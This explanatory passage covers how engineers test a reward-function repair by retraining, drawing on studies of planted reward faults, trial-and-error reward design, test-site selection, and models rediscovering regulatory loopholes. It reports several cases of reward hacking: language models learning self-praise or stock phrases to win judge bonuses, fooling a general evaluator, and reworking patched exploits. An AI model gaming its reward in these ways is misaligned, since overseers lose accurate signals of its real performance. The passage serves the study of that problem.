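1. Before retraining, write down what the system should do at each test site if the diagnosis is right, and what it should do if the main rival is right.
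2. Retrain with the reward unchanged. This control run shows whether the behavior returns when nobody has repaired anything.
3. Retrain with the suspected value added and everything else the same.
4. Retrain with a rival term in its place, weighted heavily enough to change the original behavior.
5. Repeat each version with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a training run.
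6. Try every version at new sites, including some where the candidates lead to different behavior.
7. Ask the people who objected to judge the results. They should look for new faults as well as the old one, and check that the system still does its job.

The last check matters because a robot that never leaves the depot crosses no flowers.

Suppose three sites each have a short route over two paved cells and a long route over four, and only the short route meets the obstacles named in the column headings.

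| Term added | Flower bed and window | Flower bed only | Window only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Short | Short | Short |
| 3 per flower-bed cell | Long | Long | Short |
| 3 for passing a window | Long | Short | Long |
| Both | Long | Long | Long |

At the first site, all three patches look equally good. If the owner objects to the short route at the second site and accepts it at the third, only the flower penalty gives the right route everywhere. If the owner accepts the short route at both, neither term explains the original complaint, and the engineers should go back to their list.

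A correct diagnosis can fail this test. With a penalty of only 1 per flower-bed cell, the shortcut would incur a total penalty of 3 and the robot would still take it, so engineers should try several weights before dropping a candidate. The person's beliefs may also be wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a supervisor who confused two switches and would reject any reward that worked. If the system is exploiting a bug, Dharna and colleagues advise fixing the environment, so the run that tests this explanation should keep the old reward and use a repaired simulator.

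### How many runs are enough

The results of training a large system depend a good deal on chance. Suppose an exploit appears in 60% of control runs. One patched run without it is weak evidence that the patch works, since a useless patch would give the same result 40% of the time. Five clean runs would happen only about 1% of the time with a useless patch. But if the exploit appears in just 10% of control runs, five clean runs would happen 59% of the time with a useless patch, and the engineers would need 29 clean runs to bring that below 5%. A team that can do only one full training run can't use this test on a rare exploit.

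*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, says that a defensible report on reward hacking should state, among other things, the number of independent runs, the rule used to decide what counts as an exploit, and whether the behavior persists after someone closes the loophole. The survey also mentions a comparison that resembles a control run. On one tool-use benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests that the extra training contributed to the problem, but the comparison can't identify a faulty term in the reward because the models differ by a whole training process.

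### Evidence from planted faults

Wang and colleagues developed their log-reading detector, RHDA, in an environment called CHERRL. They reversed the retraining test by adding a known fault to a sound reward and watching for the behavior it should produce. One judge, a language model, scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus when the answer contained a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers tested each one on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

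Retraining to test a repair can produce a run that looks clean even when the reward still contains a fault. In one of those two runs the reward favored blessing phrases throughout, and in the other it favored a fixed format, but the model never learned to exploit either. Wang and colleagues suspect that these patterns were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover them in time.

Length matters too. An engineer who stopped every run at step 300 would have seen hacking in only three of the six.

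| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.11 and 0.20, and the ratio about 0.54. In both tasks, the higher the ratio, the earlier the hacking began. With three runs per task, this order would appear in both tasks one time in 36 if the ratio had nothing to do with timing. The pattern probably arises because training reinforces habits that accompany good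 answers, so those habits are already common when the bonus starts to matter. After a repair, engineers should therefore expect exploits that resemble good work to appear first, and should train for much longer to find the others.

Once the model has found an exploit, how fast it spreads seems to depend on how hard it is to produce. When the researchers asked the model for each pattern directly, it produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The fixed format was also the only exploit that spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. These results come from one small model, and a more capable one might find the format no harder than the other patterns.

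CHERRL also shows that a repair can look like a success or a failure depending on the test used to judge it. The model that learned self-praise on the instruction task scored 23.7 on a separate test of following instructions, against 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Anyone using Arena-Hard to choose between the two rewards would have kept the faulty one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hacked answers matched that evaluator's preferences. In their survey of reward hacking, a different Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. Engineers should therefore test a repair with an evaluator that differs as much as possible from the one used in the reward.

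### Good timing, wrong cause

The step-by-step monitors missed three hacks, all on health questions, and giving the monitors the training score as well didn't help. RHDA missed none, but its explanations were less reliable than the dates it gave.

In one health run, the planted fault rewarded closing phrases such as "feel free". The best version of RHDA dated the onset to within five steps but labeled the problem as length inflation, even though it cited the phrase as evidence. Another version dated the self-praise on health questions to within a single step but attributed it to a format template. Wang and colleagues did not grade these labels or train with rewards repaired based on them.

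If an engineer believed the first label, they would penalize long answers. But the model could still earn the same bonus by ending a short answer with the phrase. The engineer would discover the mistake after retraining if they checked for the phrase as well as the length.

### Rewards that fit one learning algorithm

Engineers who repeatedly patch a reward and retrain are following common practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports trial-and-error tuning of the reward in all eight publications whose authors described their design process. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues found that 92% of the 24 experts they surveyed had also used trial and error, and they were the first to study its consequences.

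Booth and colleagues used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents avoided hunger. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07).

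For example, one reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 were fed for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of their 400,000 training steps, compared with 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99. An engineer who kept adjusting a reward until it worked at 0.8 could easily have ended up with this one.

The researchers next asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was sound in at least the easy layouts, 15 had passed over an earlier reward that did much better with some standard algorithm. One of them submitted a reward that scored 1,031 with a common algorithm after trying one that scored 138,092 with it.

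Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one in at least one layout. The best policy was the intended one for 83% of the rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. On the smaller grid, food could be three or nine steps from the water. An agent that leaves the water has a 27% chance of becoming thirsty within three steps and a 61% chance within nine. With the longer walk, the best policy under this reward is to stay by the water, hungry, and collect 0.5 at every step, a flaw that testing only the easy layout would have missed.

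People usually made this mistake because they ranked the four conditions from best to worst, as 83% of them did aloud, without adding up the reward the agent would collect over time. The same mistake is easy to make when patching a reward function. A penalty that looks proportionate for one flower-bed cell can be far too small to deter the agent from cutting through the bed when that saves twenty paved cells.

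A patched reward may fix the behavior because it suits the learning algorithm, without supplying what the original reward left out. Repeating the test with a second algorithm helps to detect this, but if the patch fails there, the second algorithm may simply have learned badly. Booth and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the best policy under each reward directly. For larger systems, engineers can at least compare the scores that the patched reward gives to the wanted and unwanted behavior. The study covers a single toy task with an agreed measure of success, which designers looking for an omitted value don't have.

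### Searching for sites where the repair fails

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, used inverse reward design to choose test environments. Their method treats every reward the designer has written as evidence about the intended one. It then samples many environments and proposes the one where the designer's next revision should reduce uncertainty the most. The designer watches what the current reward produces there, revises it, and repeats the process. If flowers and windows were the two candidates for what the delivery robot's reward left out, an environment with only one of them would be an excellent choice, but one with both would be nearly useless.

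The researchers tested the method on a simulated car merging into another lane, with a reward made of six features. With simulated designers, the method improved the reward faster than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Crowded roads often caused no failure, probably because earlier revisions of the reward had already dealt with them, while a fairly empty road with two other cars produced a crash. In a study with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution, the method also led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. Some of the failures it exposed broke none of those rules. In several, the car nearly hit another, and an automatic search for violations would not have found these cases.

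When a designer adds a feature, the method recalculates from all the earlier rewards. This is useful once a diagnosis has added flowers to the list of features. Until then, the method would propose a site with a flower bed only by accident, if at all, because it can represent uncertainty only about listed features. He and Dragan also note that their method works best when the pool of environments covers everything the system will meet after deployment.

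### Exploits that follow a patch

After the engineers add a penalty of 3 for flower-bed cells, the robot might find a route over two paved cells and a corner of the neighbor's lawn. The reward has no term for the lawn, so the route's total penalty is only 2, less than the detour's. This route spares the flowers but annoys the neighbor. That doesn't refute the diagnosis, because the original reward omitted both the flowers and the lawn.

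In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) followed such substitutions over many rounds. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with the historical amendments removed. A language model wrote plans for someone operating under the rules, and a simulator scored the results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, gave any plan that broke the rule a reward of zero, and continued training. In the systems based on real regulations, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real institutions had later closed. The same model found 43% when it was given the growing list of rules but no training.

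One of these systems reconstructs US law on generic drugs. The model first delayed a competitor by using several 30-month stays, a loophole that Congress closed in 2003. After that was closed, the model used settlements that pay the competitor to wait, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. It then tried tactics such as switching patients to slightly altered products. Bills before Congress would restrict these tactics, but no law yet does.

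When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the systems, scores peaked early but the model kept finding new loopholes. Many later plans used the same mechanism as before, reworded to comply with the patch. Liu and colleagues blame patches that ruled out the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism. Increasing the existing penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 times delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found.

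The experiment probably overstates how often a good repair would fail. Training gave extra reward to any plan that beat the best score so far, which pushed the model to keep searching. The patches were also prohibitions, closer to telling the robot to avoid one flower bed than to adding a penalty for damaging plants. Still, engineers under pressure often write patches like these.

Engineers can look for the next exploit without retraining by scripting the behavior themselves and calculating its reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used this check on rewards for making a simulated humanoid walk and crawl. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. To find out whether training had merely produced oddities, the researchers programmed one humanoid to hop facing backward and another to rock in place.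 Both earned about as much as the nine trained policies, so the reward itself was at fault. The delivery robot's engineers could likewise calculate the reward for the route over the lawn before releasing the patch.

The same paper compares systems that use a language model to write a reward, train on it and revise it automatically. Further rounds brought less and less improvement, which the paper attributes to revisions that mostly adjust the weights of existing terms. Such a loop is badly suited to repairing an omission, which needs a new term. Watching the result on video isn't always enough either, because force is hard to see. In one task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

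Repeated patching needs a stopping rule, just as regular updates to a proxy do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves one for its own method, which corrects a reward using people's comparisons between the trained system and a reference system. Once a further correction no longer changes the best policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes, among other things, that the corrected reward agrees with every comparison. The guarantee is worthwhile if the reference is a cautious robot that always takes the paved detour, but the repaired robot may still trample lawns if the reference does.

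### What a passed test supports

Suppose the flower penalty works across ten seeds, twenty new sites and two learning algorithms, and no new exploit appears. The engineers can conclude that adding the term was sufficient in the cases they tried, but not that the owner had flowers in mind. Perhaps the owner dislikes wheel tracks in soft soil, and every flower bed at the test sites had soft soil. A penalty for soft soil would then have produced the same routes at all twenty sites, and running more seeds would not distinguish the two explanations.

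The difference appears when the gardener digs over a bare patch for next year's vegetables. With the flower penalty, the robot drives across it. The engineers could have caught this problem without another training run by showing the owner a picture of freshly dug earth and asking whether the robot may cross it.
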